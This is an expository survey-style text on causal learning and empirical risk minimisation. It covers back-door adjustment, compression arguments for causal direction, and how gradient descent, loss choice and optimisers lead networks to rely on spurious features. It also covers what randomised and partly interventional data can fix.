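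Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, call additive noise a very strong requirement, and the additive noise method does badly when the noise isn't additive. Dhir and colleagues score methods for finding the causal direction between two variables on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The additive noise method scores 90.7 on simulated data with additive noise and 25.5 on another simulated collection. On the Tübingen collection of real cause–effect pairs, it scores 63.9 and the linear non-Gaussian method scores 31.1.

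A researcher can also supply the causal graph directly. If a set of measured variables Z accounts for all the confounding between X and Y, then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z)

where the sum runs over the values of z. This is the back-door formula. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, doctors tend to give a drug to patients with hypertension. Of the patients who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of the others. Patients with a natural resistance to the disease are more likely to have hypertension, and so to receive the drug, and the drug helps only them. Applying the formula with hypertension as Z gives the true effects of the two policies. If everyone took the drug 25% would survive, and if nobody did 40% would.

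Now suppose instead that the drug caused the hypertension and there were no confounders. The data could be the same, but adjusting for hypertension would be a mistake, and the correct survival rates would be the raw ones, 74% with the drug and 32% without. Because the data are the same, a network that predicts survival from drug and hypertension has the same loss under either graph, even though whether to give the drug depends on which graph is correct.

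Even a correct causal graph does not always determine the effects of interventions. Emadi proves that it does so for all interventions if the noise terms are independent and every combination of values has positive probability, but that large gaps can remain if there are hidden confounders. Montagna and Locatello prove that data from several environments can also be used to find the graph under certain assumptions.

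### Whether compression favours the true model

Janzing and Schölkopf argue that when two causal models fit equally well, the true one is usually simpler. In an example adapted from theirs, a heater is on half the time (X), and the room temperature (Y) follows one bell curve when the heater is on and another of the same width when it is off. The causal direction is simple to describe. A coin flip determines whether the heater is on, and the temperature follows a bell curve whose centre depends on the result. The reverse direction requires a temperature distribution that may have two humps and an S-shaped curve for the probability that the heater is on at each temperature. The midpoint and steepness of the S-curve have to match the positions and width of the humps exactly, which would be a coincidence if temperature determined whether the heater was on.

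The general idea is the principle of independent mechanisms. The distribution of a cause contains no information about the mechanism that turns it into its effect. Marx and Vreeken (2021), in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, use the altitude and temperature of cities. Lifting a city into the air would change its temperature by the usual rule, but turning on the heating in every house would not change its altitude. If K(P) is the length of the shortest computer program that computes P, called its Kolmogorov complexity, and X is the cause, then the principle implies

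K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) ≤ K(P(Y)) + K(P(X | Y))

up to an additive constant. A learner that looked for the shortest description would therefore tend to find the causal direction.

This is a serious argument, but it concerns the length of the model rather than training loss. Marx and Vreeken split the length of a full description into the length of the model and the length of the data given the model. They prove that the expected length of the second part is the joint entropy in both directions. Log loss measures only this second part, so the causal model's entire advantage is in the length of the model, which is not part of the ERM objective.

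The argument would apply to a trained network only if training compared descriptions in both directions, which ordinary supervised learning never does. A network that predicts mood from exercise has no model of how exercise is distributed. It may well be biased towards simple functions, but the simplicity of its function from exercise to mood concerns only one of the four terms in the inequality. The difference between the directions also depends on how description length is measured. Marx and Vreeken warn that it can vanish if the description of P(X | Y) is allowed to reuse information from the data on Y.

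Choosing the simplest model also works only if the true causal model is the simplest. The inequality allows ties, as with exercise and mood, where the two models contain the same numbers. Emadi constructs a family of models in which simplicity would usually mislead. One coin flip decides the values of 20 other variables, in two layers of ten, and all 21 variables always agree. The data are half all-zeros and half all-ones, which takes one line to describe. Yet each of the 100 possible arrows from one layer to the other may be present or absent, so 2¹⁰⁰ causal models fit the data, and they differ on what happens when someone sets a variable in the upper layer to 0. The simplest has none of these arrows. If a separate coin flip decided whether each arrow was present in the true graph, the simplest model would almost certainly be wrong. This is a worst case, since real variables rarely agree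 perfectly, but it shows that highly compressible data can leave much of the causal structure undetermined.

Compression methods have had some practical success. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so these methods approximate it. *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression* (2025) presents one that still assumes the independence of mechanisms. Dhir and colleagues use a Bayesian version. They fit a flexible model in each direction, with separate priors for the cause and the mechanism, and compare the average likelihood over the prior instead of the best likelihood, because the average penalises needless complexity. Their method scores 78.3 on the Tübingen pairs, above the other methods they compare, and between 81.9 and 98.9 on the simulated collections. So simplicity is evidence about causal direction, at least for pairs without hidden confounders. But the researchers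 had to build the comparison and choose the priors, and they show that the estimated error rate can be wrong if those priors are far from the truth.

### Regularisation against confounding

*Causal Regularization* (Janzing, 2019) argues that when there are hidden confounders, the training loss should include a penalty for large weights, as in ridge regression and the lasso, even with unlimited data. The penalty is usually meant to prevent overfitting, so it would normally shrink as the data grow. The model is Y = Xa + E, where X is now a list of inputs, a is the list of their causal effects, and hidden common causes make E correlate with X. Ordinary regression then returns a plus an error. Janzing proves that if the confounders act on the inputs and the label with suitably random weights, this error has the same distribution as the error from a small sample, so shrinking the regression weights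 reduces both.

Janzing simulated confounded data with 30 inputs and 1,000 examples to compare two ways of choosing the penalty in ridge regression. A run succeeded if the estimated effects were clearly closer to the truth than both ordinary regression and a guess of zero for every effect. Ridge regression succeeded in 69% of runs when the penalty came from an estimate of the confounding, and in 8% when it came from cross-validation, the standard method. Cross-validation chose too weak a penalty because it selects the one that predicts best on held-out data, which contain the same confounding. On data from an optical device with a known confounder, Janzing's method clearly improved the estimates in 3 of 12 cases and made none worse.

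These gains come from accepting a higher training loss than ordinary regression gives, so they are not evidence that minimising loss finds causes. They also depend on the assumption about random weights, and Janzing asks readers not to quote the result without it. In the hospital without severity records, regression gives the dose a weight of −1, but its true effect is +1. A penalty of this kind can shrink the weight towards 0 but can't make it positive, however large the penalty is.

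## Theorems on training when the cause alone would suffice

If every photograph is sharp, the animal's shape determines the label, so the best predictor uses only the shape. The cows on sand and camels on grass in the data also make it clear that the label follows shape rather than background. Yet trained networks often rely on the background.

The explanation must involve training itself, which uses a limited number of examples and steps and reaches only one of many predictors with nearly the same loss. In an influential 2020 paper, Shah and colleagues studied simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to rely on simple features and neglect complex ones. In another, Sagawa and colleagues found that overparameterisation, having more parameters than training examples, can increase reliance on spurious features when training gives extra weight to minority groups. But Puli, Zhang and colleagues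 (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that Sagawa's spurious feature still carried information about the label given the causal feature, so the best predictor used both. Later theorems cover cases in which the best predictor does not use the spurious feature.

### Margins

Let the label y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x, and predicts the label from its sign. The margin on an example is y(w·x), which is positive if the prediction is correct and larger if the classifier is more confident. The log loss on the example is ln(1 + e^(−margin)).

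This loss never reaches zero. If some weights classify every training example correctly, doubling them doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so the weights keep growing as long as training continues. Only their direction affects the predicted labels, and usually many directions classify the whole training set correctly.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved which direction gradient descent approaches. It is that of the max-margin classifier, which solves this problem:

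minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The preference comes from the gradient, not from any explicit statement of this problem in the log loss. Each example counts in the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−margin), so an example with a margin of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with a margin of 20. Eventually the examples with the smallest margins supply almost the whole gradient, and the weights become a combination of those examples, which characterises the max-margin solution.

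The theorem holds for any starting point, provided that a linear classifier can separate the data and the steps are small enough. Weaker versions hold for some neural networks, where training approaches a point that meets the necessary conditions for a maximum margin but may not achieve it.

### Four points

A preference for large margins does not by itself explain why a classifier uses the background. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) show this in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* with a simplified version of the cows-and-camels example. The causal feature x₁ equals the label. The spurious feature x₂ equals the label in a fraction p of examples and has the opposite sign in the rest, so every example falls on one of four points.

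The margin is w₁ + w₂ on every majority example and w₁ − w₂ on every minority example. Both must be at least 1. Adding the two conditions gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the smallest solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The max-margin classifier gives the background no weight even if 99.9% of cows stand on grass, because the number of examples that share a condition does not affect the solution.

Nagarajan and colleagues then looked for what this explanation leaves out, using an easy task. The causal features determine the label and have the same distribution in every environment. The spurious feature takes two values in training, is independent of the causal features among examples with the same label, and is a separate input. They found two ways that a linear classifier can still learn to use the spurious feature.

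### Geometric skew

Real cows are not all equally easy to recognise. Suppose that x₁ is 1 for a cow in full view and 0.2 for a cow half hidden behind a fence, with the same values negated for camels. The background x₂ is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. Half-hidden animals are rare, so in this training set they happen to occur only in the majority group. Two conditions then matter:

0.2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 (half-hidden cow on grass)

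w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1 (cow in full view on sand)

A classifier that used only shape would need w₁ = 5, which gives ‖w‖² = 25. The solution with the smallest norm is w₁ = 5/3 and w₂ = 2/3, with ‖w‖² of about 3.2. It classifies every training example correctly, but a half-hidden cow on sand scores 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the classifier labels it a camel.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this geometric skew. Let w_all be the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1 using causal features alone, and let w_min be the smallest weights that do so for the minority group only. If r = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖ and the spurious feature takes the values ±1, the spurious weight w_s of the max-margin classifier satisfies

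1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1

In the fence example, r is 0.2, so the theorem puts the spurious weight between 0.11 and 4. Its actual value is 0.67. The bounds are loose, but they show that the spurious weight is close to 1 or higher when r is close to 0, and that it cannot be positive when r is 1.

On handwritten digits and on small photographs, the researchers found that the norm of the max-margin classifier grows with the number of examples. They suspect this is because larger samples contain harder examples, but do not prove it. A classifier therefore needs smaller weights to fit a small minority group than to fit the whole data set, which produces the skew. They also trained a max-margin classifier to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a two-valued "background colour" as an extra input, and tested it with the colours reversed. Its accuracy fell steadily as they strengthened the correlation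 between colour and label in training.

A positive spurious weight is not necessarily harmful, however. Puli and colleagues describe a classifier that has one and still labels every test example correctly. The weight does harm only if the spurious feature can outweigh the causal one.

### Statistical skew

Gradient descent only approaches the max-margin classifier, and does so slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that after t steps the loss is roughly proportional to 1/t, but the distance from the max-margin direction is typically proportional to 1/ln t, which shrinks much more slowly. The direction may therefore still be noticeably different from the max-margin one when the loss is already tiny.

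The four points show how a spurious correlation makes this worse. To keep the algebra short, replace the log loss with e^(−margin), which behaves similarly, start both weights at zero and let the steps be very small. Write u = w₁ + w₂ for the majority margin and v = w₁ − w₂ for the minority margin. Gradient descent gives

du/dt = 2p e^(−u) and dv/dt = 2(1 − p) e^(−v)

The solutions are

u = ln(1 + 2pt) and v = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

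The spurious weight, (u − v)/2, tends to ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) and never returns to zero. Its influence declines only because the causal weight, (u + v)/2, keeps growing. The table gives the weights for p = 0.9, where t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

| t | Causal weight | Spurious weight | Ratio of spurious to causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
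| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.083 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 20.21 | 1.10 | 0.054 |

Getting the ratio down to 0.01 would take a t of about 10⁴⁸. If p were 0.5, the spurious weight would be zero throughout.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this statistical skew. They prove that in any of their easy tasks without geometric skew, the spurious feature's contribution to the output, relative to that of the causal features, shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, multiplied by a factor that grows with p. At the start of training, every example has about the same loss, so the larger group determines the direction of the update and the model comes to rely on the spurious feature. Later gradients are too small to undo this quickly.

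The classifier makes no mistakes on the four points, because the minority margin v is always positive. At t = 1,000, the background would have to be about six times as strong as in training before it outweighed the shape. Statistical skew therefore causes errors only if the spurious feature grows stronger or the causal feature is weak.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. Together the copies formed a control set with neither skew. The researchers then duplicated the copy that agreed until it outnumbered the other by 10 to 1. Duplicates add no new conditions, so the max-margin classifier stays the same. But networks trained on the duplicated set lost more accuracy than those trained on the control set when the spurious feature's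 strength and its correlation with the label changed. This happened with a fully connected network on digits and with a ResNet, a standard image network, on photographs.

The same reasoning applies to the common remedy of giving minority examples more weight in the loss. Puli and colleagues note that reweighting leaves the max-margin classifier unchanged, whereas removing majority examples can change it.

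### Memorising the exceptions

Puli and colleagues found a more severe failure by adding noise. Their inputs are

x = (Bz, y, δ)

The spurious feature z equals the label y with probability 0.9 in training. The factor B makes it larger than the causal feature, which is y itself. The remaining inputs δ are independent standard Gaussian noise.

A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs and B = 10 reached a training loss of around 10⁻⁹ after 50,000 passes through the data. On test data where z equalled the label with probability 0.1, its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing. Accuracy was about 90% on new majority examples and about 30% on new minority examples. The classifier had fewer parameters than examples, so overparameterisation did not cause the low test accuracy.

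In training, the classifier got the minority examples right by using the noise. Each example has its own random noise vector, and with enough noise inputs these vectors are nearly orthogonal. Weights equal to the sum of the minority examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, therefore push each minority example strongly towards its correct label. This push grows in proportion to the number of inputs d, while the disturbance to a majority example grows only as √d.

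This solution can have a smaller ‖w‖² than using the cause. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, only 10 of them in the minority group, with 3,000 inputs and B = 10. Using the causal feature alone requires a weight of 1, so ‖w‖² = 1. Without the causal feature, a weight of about 0.17 on the spurious feature is enough to classify the majority group, and noise weights whose squares add up to about 0.03 are enough to classify the ten exceptions. ‖w‖² is then less than 0.1. The max-margin classifier has the smallest ‖w‖² of any solution, so its causal weight cannot exceed √0.1, or about 0.32.

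The theorem makes this precise for n training examples with k in the minority group. If n is large enough, k is below n/10, and

d ≥ C₁ k ln(3n) and B > C₂ √(d/k)

for certain constants C₁ and C₂, then with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) the spurious feature contributes more to the max-margin classifier's output than the causal feature does. Accuracy on new minority examples is then at most 50%, because their noise is fresh and the memorised weights do not help.

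The theorem may not cover the experiment. With 1,000 examples and about 100 in the minority group, k ln(3n) is roughly 800, so 300 inputs would be enough only if C₁ were below 0.37. Training also stopped well short of the limit the theorem describes, so slow convergence may account for some of the failure.

### Equal margins as a remedy

The max-margin classifier allows some margins to be much larger than others. Using a spurious feature makes margins unequal because it raises those of majority examples and lowers those of minority examples. Puli and colleagues propose making all the margins equal. They prove that in their linear task, if there are more training examples than inputs, the only classifiers with the same positive margin on every training example are those that use the causal feature alone. The causal feature gives equal margins, and because the noise is random, no other combination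 of the inputs does so when the examples outnumber them.

Log loss keeps falling as a margin grows, so it does not favour equal margins. Puli and colleagues tried four losses that fall until the margin reaches some threshold and then rise. One of them is log loss plus a penalty proportional to the square of the classifier's output.

They tested these losses on neural networks and measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and spurious feature the network gets wrong most often. On Waterbirds, where the background is the spurious feature, ordinary training reached 70.8% and the new losses reached 75.9% to 80.5%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, ordinary training reached 72.8% and the new losses 79.4% to 82.8%. On CivilComments, a set of online comments, ordinary training reached 60.1% and the new losses 67.8% to 69.9%. These are averages over only two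 runs, but all four losses beat ordinary training on every data set. They also beat it when the researchers tuned the settings without knowing which group each example belonged to.

The remedy takes little compute, but on these data sets the network still misclassifies about a fifth to a third of its worst group. The proof doesn't cover such networks either. When a network has more parameters than training examples, many classifiers have equal margins, and some of them may use the spurious feature.

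### Squared loss and the price of a penalty

Squared loss with labels of ±1 already favours equal margins, because it penalises outputs that overshoot the label. In Puli's linear task, least squares with more examples than input dimensions would use only the causal feature.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies squared loss in more detail. In its linear model, the label depends on the causal inputs plus noise, and the spurious inputs correlate with the causal ones. The causal inputs no longer determine the label completely, but the spurious inputs add no further information about it, so the best predictor ignores them. Bombari and Mondelli measure a model's reliance on the spurious inputs by keeping an example's spurious part, swapping in an unrelated causal part, and computing the covariance between the model's output and the original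 label. With photographs, this would mean pasting a truck onto a boat's blue background and checking whether the output still leans towards "boat".

Ordinary least squares passes this test. Its average reliance is zero, and its reliance in any one data set also tends to zero as the number of inputs grows, provided the examples far outnumber them. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the loss, fails. For example, a causal and a spurious input might each have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9 and true weights of 1 and 0. With unlimited data and λ = 0.1, ridge regression gives them weights of 0.725 and 0.225. It does this because splitting the weight between two strongly correlated inputs reduces the sum of squared weights with little loss of accuracy.

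A penalty also helps by reducing the effect of label noise when data are limited. Bombari and Mondelli prove that if the causal inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and there are enough examples per input, the penalty with the lowest test loss on the training distribution is in a range where reliance on the spurious inputs is positive and still increases with the penalty. An engineer who tunes the penalty on held-out data from that distribution will therefore choose one that leaves the model partly reliant on the spurious inputs. The penalty moves the weights away from the true effects here, where the causes are among the inputs, whereas Janzing found that a ridge penalty could bring them closer when there are hidden confounders.

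An overparameterised model can behave as if it had a penalty even when none was added. Bombari and Mondelli prove this for random features models, networks with a fixed random first layer and a trained second layer. With far more parameters than examples, such a model gives nearly the same outputs as ridge regression with an effective penalty above zero. The size of this penalty depends on the activation function, and is about 0.05 in one of their simulations, with 2,000 examples and a tanh activation. A fully trained two-layer network also relied on the spurious feature with almost no added penalty, both on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks. Overparameterisation therefore contributes to reliance on spurious features, though Puli's experiment shows that such reliance can also occur without it.

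### Learning the simple feature first

The features compared so far are equally simple, since a linear classifier can use any of them directly. Shah and colleagues built data sets with one linearly separable feature and one that required a more complicated boundary. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes their finding that two-layer networks relied heavily on the simple feature, even when it was slightly less predictive than the complex one.

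Several theorems explain why a spurious feature can come first. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, analyse a two-layer convolutional network whose activation function cubes its input. Let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the spurious and causal features, and α the proportion of training examples in the majority group. The network learns the spurious feature first if

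β_s³(2α − 1) > β_c³

If 95% of the examples are in the majority group, the spurious feature needs to be only 4% stronger than the causal feature. After a certain number of steps, the network has learned almost nothing about the causal feature, and its worst-group accuracy is zero. With balanced groups, the gradient towards the spurious feature starts at zero. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar condition without the cubes. Under that condition, the spurious feature would need to be 11% stronger for the same 95% majority.

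These theorems describe early training. Puli and colleagues object that an early preference does not explain why a network fails to learn the more predictive feature later. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) addresses this question by following training for longer.

Each example is a list of d bits with values ±1. The label is +1 if the first two bits differ and −1 if they match, which is the exclusive or (XOR) rule. Neither bit alone helps predict the label, so no linear rule can use them. The third bit is spurious and equals the label except in a proportion λ of the examples. The other bits are random. A two-layer network trains on a fresh batch of examples at every step, so it cannot succeed by memorising. Its output is an average over neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the bits, sets the sum to zero if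 it is negative, and multiplies the result by an output weight.

In a very short opening phase, each neuron's weight on the third bit takes the same sign as its output weight, so the neuron pushes the output in the direction of the third bit. In the next phase, the weights on the third bit and the XOR weights both grow geometrically, but each step pushes the XOR weights less, by a factor of roughly √d, so they fall far behind. At the end of this phase, the network's predictions just follow the third bit.

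The final phase takes up most of training. The majority examples now have large margins and contribute little to the gradient. The weights on the third bit keep growing, but more slowly, while the XOR weights grow at a rate exponentially small in the majority margin. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that at the end of training, with high probability, accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority group and at most d^(−C) on the minority group, where d is the number of bits and C is a constant. As d grows, these accuracies tend to 1 and 0. Training lasts about as long as the same kind of network needs to learn XOR without a spurious bit.

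The proof requires λ to be much smaller than 1/ln d, so as the number of bits grows, the correlation must strengthen and the minority group's share of the data must shrink to zero. The outcome appears to be different if λ stays constant, because the spurious weights stop growing when the majority margin reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ). The network then gives the best possible probabilities based on the third bit alone, and the loss can fall further only if the network learns XOR. In simulations with 100 bits and a large enough λ, some neurons learned XOR after about 500 steps while others kept the spurious bit, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly.

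For constant λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof covers only a simplified model of a single neuron. In that model the XOR weight eventually overtakes the spurious weight, but this can take a long time. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, reducing the minority group from 10% to 1% of the data makes it take 4.7 times as long. So whether simplicity bias causes a delay or a lasting failure depends on how small the minority group is and when training stops.

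### The choice of optimiser

Most of the theorems above concern gradient descent or its stochastic version, SGD, which estimates the gradient from a batch of examples. Many engineers instead use Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. In a simplified setting with two informative inputs, Vasudeva and colleagues prove that gradient descent learns to use only the input that allows a linear rule, while a basic form of Adam learns to use both.

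They also trained networks on images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The vehicle determined the label, and the digit agreed with it 95% of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. Retraining only the last layer of each network on data with balanced groups raised these figures to 71.0% and 84.7%. Even the SGD network had therefore learned a good deal about vehicles, but its original last layer made almost no use of it.

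Adam's advantage does not hold for all data. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, added one pixel to images of digits, whose position identified the digit. They compared SGD with Muon, a recent optimiser that learns strong and weak features at about the same rate. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied more on the digit's shape and did better than Muon and Adam on images without the pixel. When the pixel was brighter, Muon did better than SGD. The pixel always matched the digit in training, so the data did not favour either feature. The choice of optimiser still affected which feature the network used, even with the same images and loss function.

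### Which of these failures more data would cure

More data from the same distribution cannot help when the best predictor uses a spurious feature, or when two causal models generate that distribution. When the cause alone would suffice for prediction, whether more data helps depends on the mechanism behind the failure.

Geometric skew can disappear as the training sample grows. In the fence example, one photograph of a half-hidden cow on sand adds the condition 0.2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1. Together with 0.2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1, this gives w₁ ≥ 5, so the max-margin classifier returns to w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 0. In general, if the causal features separate the whole distribution with some minimum margin, a large enough sample will contain cases close to the hardest in both groups. The ratio r then approaches 1, and the upper bound on the spurious weight approaches 0.

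Memorising the exceptions also stops working if the number of inputs stays fixed as the number of examples grows. With 100,000 examples and a minority group of 10%, Puli's classifier would have to use 298 noise inputs to memorise 10,000 exceptions. If the number of inputs instead grows in proportion to the data, the theorem still applies, but only if the minority group's share shrinks at least as fast as 1/ln n.

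In Bombari and Mondelli's linear model, reliance on the spurious feature vanishes with enough data if there is no penalty, but a fixed ridge penalty keeps it above zero with any amount of data. An overparameterised random features model has an effective penalty proportional to the number of input variables divided by the number of examples, so the penalty falls as data accumulate.

More data does not reduce statistical skew, because the weights on the four points depend on p and t, and extra examples in the same proportions change neither. Longer training helps, but extremely slowly, and balancing the groups removes the problem. The XOR network already receives fresh examples at every step, so its success depends on how long it trains and how many of those examples are exceptions. If no cow in the data stood on sand, a million more such photographs would contain no exceptions either, and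 the pasture detector would have the same loss as the cow detector.

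## What changes when the data come from interventions

In the hospital that gives sicker patients larger doses, the best prediction of recovery from the dose x alone is −x, although each extra unit of the drug improves recovery by 1. If the hospital instead assigns doses at random, with the same mean and variance, and we train the same network with the same loss, the best predictor becomes x, which matches the drug's true effect. So ERM can learn a causal effect, provided the data come from the right experiment.

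### Why randomisation works

Let U stand for everything that affects the label Y apart from X and the consequences of X, whether or not anyone has recorded it. Then

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, u) P(u | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, u) P(u)

where both sums run over the values of u. The two lines differ only in their weights. In ordinary records, the value of X is evidence about U, as a large dose is evidence of severe illness. A lottery makes X independent of U, so P(u | x) = P(u) and the two lines are equal. Since the best predictor depends only on P(y | x), it answers the interventional question when the data are randomised.

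Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, call the expected loss on interventional data the causal risk. A low training loss doesn't show that a model has a low causal risk. In the hospital's old records, the predictor −x has an expected squared loss of 9 and x has a loss of 17. In the lottery data, x still has a loss of 17, but −x has a loss of 25. An engineer who compared only the lowest loss on each data set would prefer the old records, even though the best predictor there has the wrong sign.

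The proof depends on several conditions and covers only the variable that the lottery sets. If the patient's age is also an input, the network learns how the effect of the dose varies with age, but it still learns only an association between age itself and the outcome.

The lottery must also set the dose that patients actually receive. Suppose that it produces only a recommended dose A, with variance 1, and that doctors then add the severity of the illness, Z, so that patients receive X = A + Z. The joint distribution of dose and recovery is then the same as in the old records, and a regression on the dose again gives it a weight of −1. Adding A as an input reduces the loss to 1 but makes the weight on the dose more misleading. Since Z = X − A, the best predictor becomes −3X + 4A.

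The effect is still recoverable because A is an instrumental variable, meaning that it influences the dose, affects recovery only through the dose and is independent of the other causes of recovery. Raising A by one unit raises the average dose by 1 and average recovery by 1, so the effect of the dose is 1. But this calculation minimises a different loss from ERM. Akbar and colleagues describe instrumental variable regression as comparing the label with the model's average output among examples that share the same value of the instrument.

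The training data must cover the values of X that matter. Akbar and colleagues note that the predictor with the lowest causal risk also has the lowest worst-case loss under changes to the distribution of X, but only if X stays within the range of values it took in training. If a trial tests doses of 0 and 10 milligrams, two networks can have the same loss on its data but make completely different predictions for a dose of 50 milligrams.

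Finally, one person's treatment must not affect another person's outcome. Suppose a vaccine protects everyone who receives it, and the infection rate among the unvaccinated is 0.4 times the unvaccinated share of the population. In a trial that vaccinates half of a town, 20% of the other half become infected, so ERM predicts an infection rate of 20% without the vaccine, but the rate would be 40% if nobody were vaccinated. Statisticians call this effect of one person's treatment on another's outcome interference. The formulas above rule it out because they treat each example as a separate draw.

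### Which variable to randomise

Randomised data do not always produce a causal predictor. In the river example, rainfall X₁ raises the river's level Y, which raises the gauge reading X₂. The table gives the best predictor after different experiments. Each experiment replaces a variable with independent noise that has the variable's original variance, which is 10 for X₁, 20 for Y and 21 for X₂.

| Randomised variable | Weight on X₁ | Weight on X₂ | Expected loss |
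|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| X₁ (the cause) | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| X₂ (the effect) | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Y (the label) | 0 | 0.952 | 0.952 |

Randomising the gauge breaks its connection with the river. The reading then contains no information about the level, and ERM returns the causal predictor.

Randomising the rainfall does not fix the problem, because the gauge still responds to the river and is as useful for prediction as before. A regression on rainfall alone would correctly give it a weight of 1, but including the gauge makes that weight wrong. The same mistake is easy to make with a clinical trial. If an engineer trains a network to predict recovery from the randomised dose and a blood test taken after recovery, the network can rely on the blood test and give the dose a weight far from its effect.

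Setting the label destroys the mechanism that the engineer wanted to learn. If someone pumps water in and out of the river at random, rainfall no longer predicts the level, and the best predictor relies entirely on the gauge. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore exclude such interventions from the environments they consider. But setting the label can help in a diagnostic problem, where the inputs are effects of the label. Researchers who infect laboratory animals at random remove any confounding between infection and, say, the scanner they use, while the symptoms remain informative.

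Randomising a feature that the network should ignore does not always make the network ignore it. In the diabetes example, breakfast is already independent of diabetes, and assigning breakfasts at random would not change that. The best predictor would still use breakfast to interpret the glucose reading. It would ignore breakfast only if someone randomised the glucose reading or removed that reading from the inputs.

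### When only part of the data is interventional

Experiments are expensive, so engineers often have a small interventional data set and a large observational one. Suppose that they merge the two without marking which rows came from which. In a fraction q of the rows, independent noise with variance 21 has replaced the gauge reading. This leaves the variance of X₂ at 21 but multiplies its covariances by 1 − q, so its covariance with X₁ falls from 10 to 10(1 − q) and its covariance with Y from 20 to 20(1 − q). The least-squares weights w₁ and w₂ solve

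10w₁ + 10(1 − q)w₂ = 10

10(1 − q)w₁ + 21w₂ = 20(1 − q)

which gives

w₂ = 10(1 − q) / (21 − 10(1 − q)²)

| Fraction randomised, q | Weight on X₁ | Weight on X₂ | Loss on ordinary rows | Loss on randomised rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.91 | 35.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.372 | 0.698 | 1.45 | 24.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.865 | 0.270 | 5.58 | 11.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 0.048 | 9.09 | 10.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

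Randomising some of the rows reduces the spurious weight, but the weight reaches zero only when every row is randomised. It depends on the proportion of randomised rows, so collecting more of both kinds in the same proportion does not help. Adding only observational data can increase the weight. For an engineer with 1,000 randomised rows, the weight on the gauge is close to 0, and adding 9,000 observational rows raises it to about 0.7. These figures are for a linear regression, but a more flexible model can partly infer which source a row came from.

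*Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) proves a similar result for a linear model in which a variable A causes B and the learner predicts A from noisy measurements of both. The weight on the measurement of B contains the factor 1 − β, where β is the fraction of the data that is interventional.

They also tested neural networks on an artificial data set shaped like a windmill. Each example is a point in the plane, where A determines which blade the point is on and B determines its distance from the centre. In observational examples B always equals A, and in interventional ones a coin flip sets B. The blades are twisted, so the boundary for A is more complicated than the one for B. The table shows how often networks trained with ERM predicted A correctly on new interventional examples.

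| Interventional share of training data | Accuracy on interventional examples |
|---|---|
| 1% | 60.2% |
| 5% | 59.5% |
| 10% | 62.8% |
| 30% | 69.9% |
| 50% | 76.9% |

A equals 1 in 60% of examples, so always guessing 1 would do about as well as the networks trained on 1% or 5% interventional data. Unlike in the river example, a point's position determines A exactly, so the best predictor makes no mistakes on either kind of data. The errors must therefore come from training, and they persist even when half of the data is interventional.

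Sampling observational and interventional data equally often during training raised accuracy from 60.2% to 70.2% when 1% of the data was interventional. Sreekumar and Boddeti's method adds a penalty for statistical dependence between the network's representations of A and B on interventional examples. Combined with equal sampling, it reached 78.4% accuracy with 1% interventional data and 88.5% with 50%. Both methods require knowing which examples are interventional.

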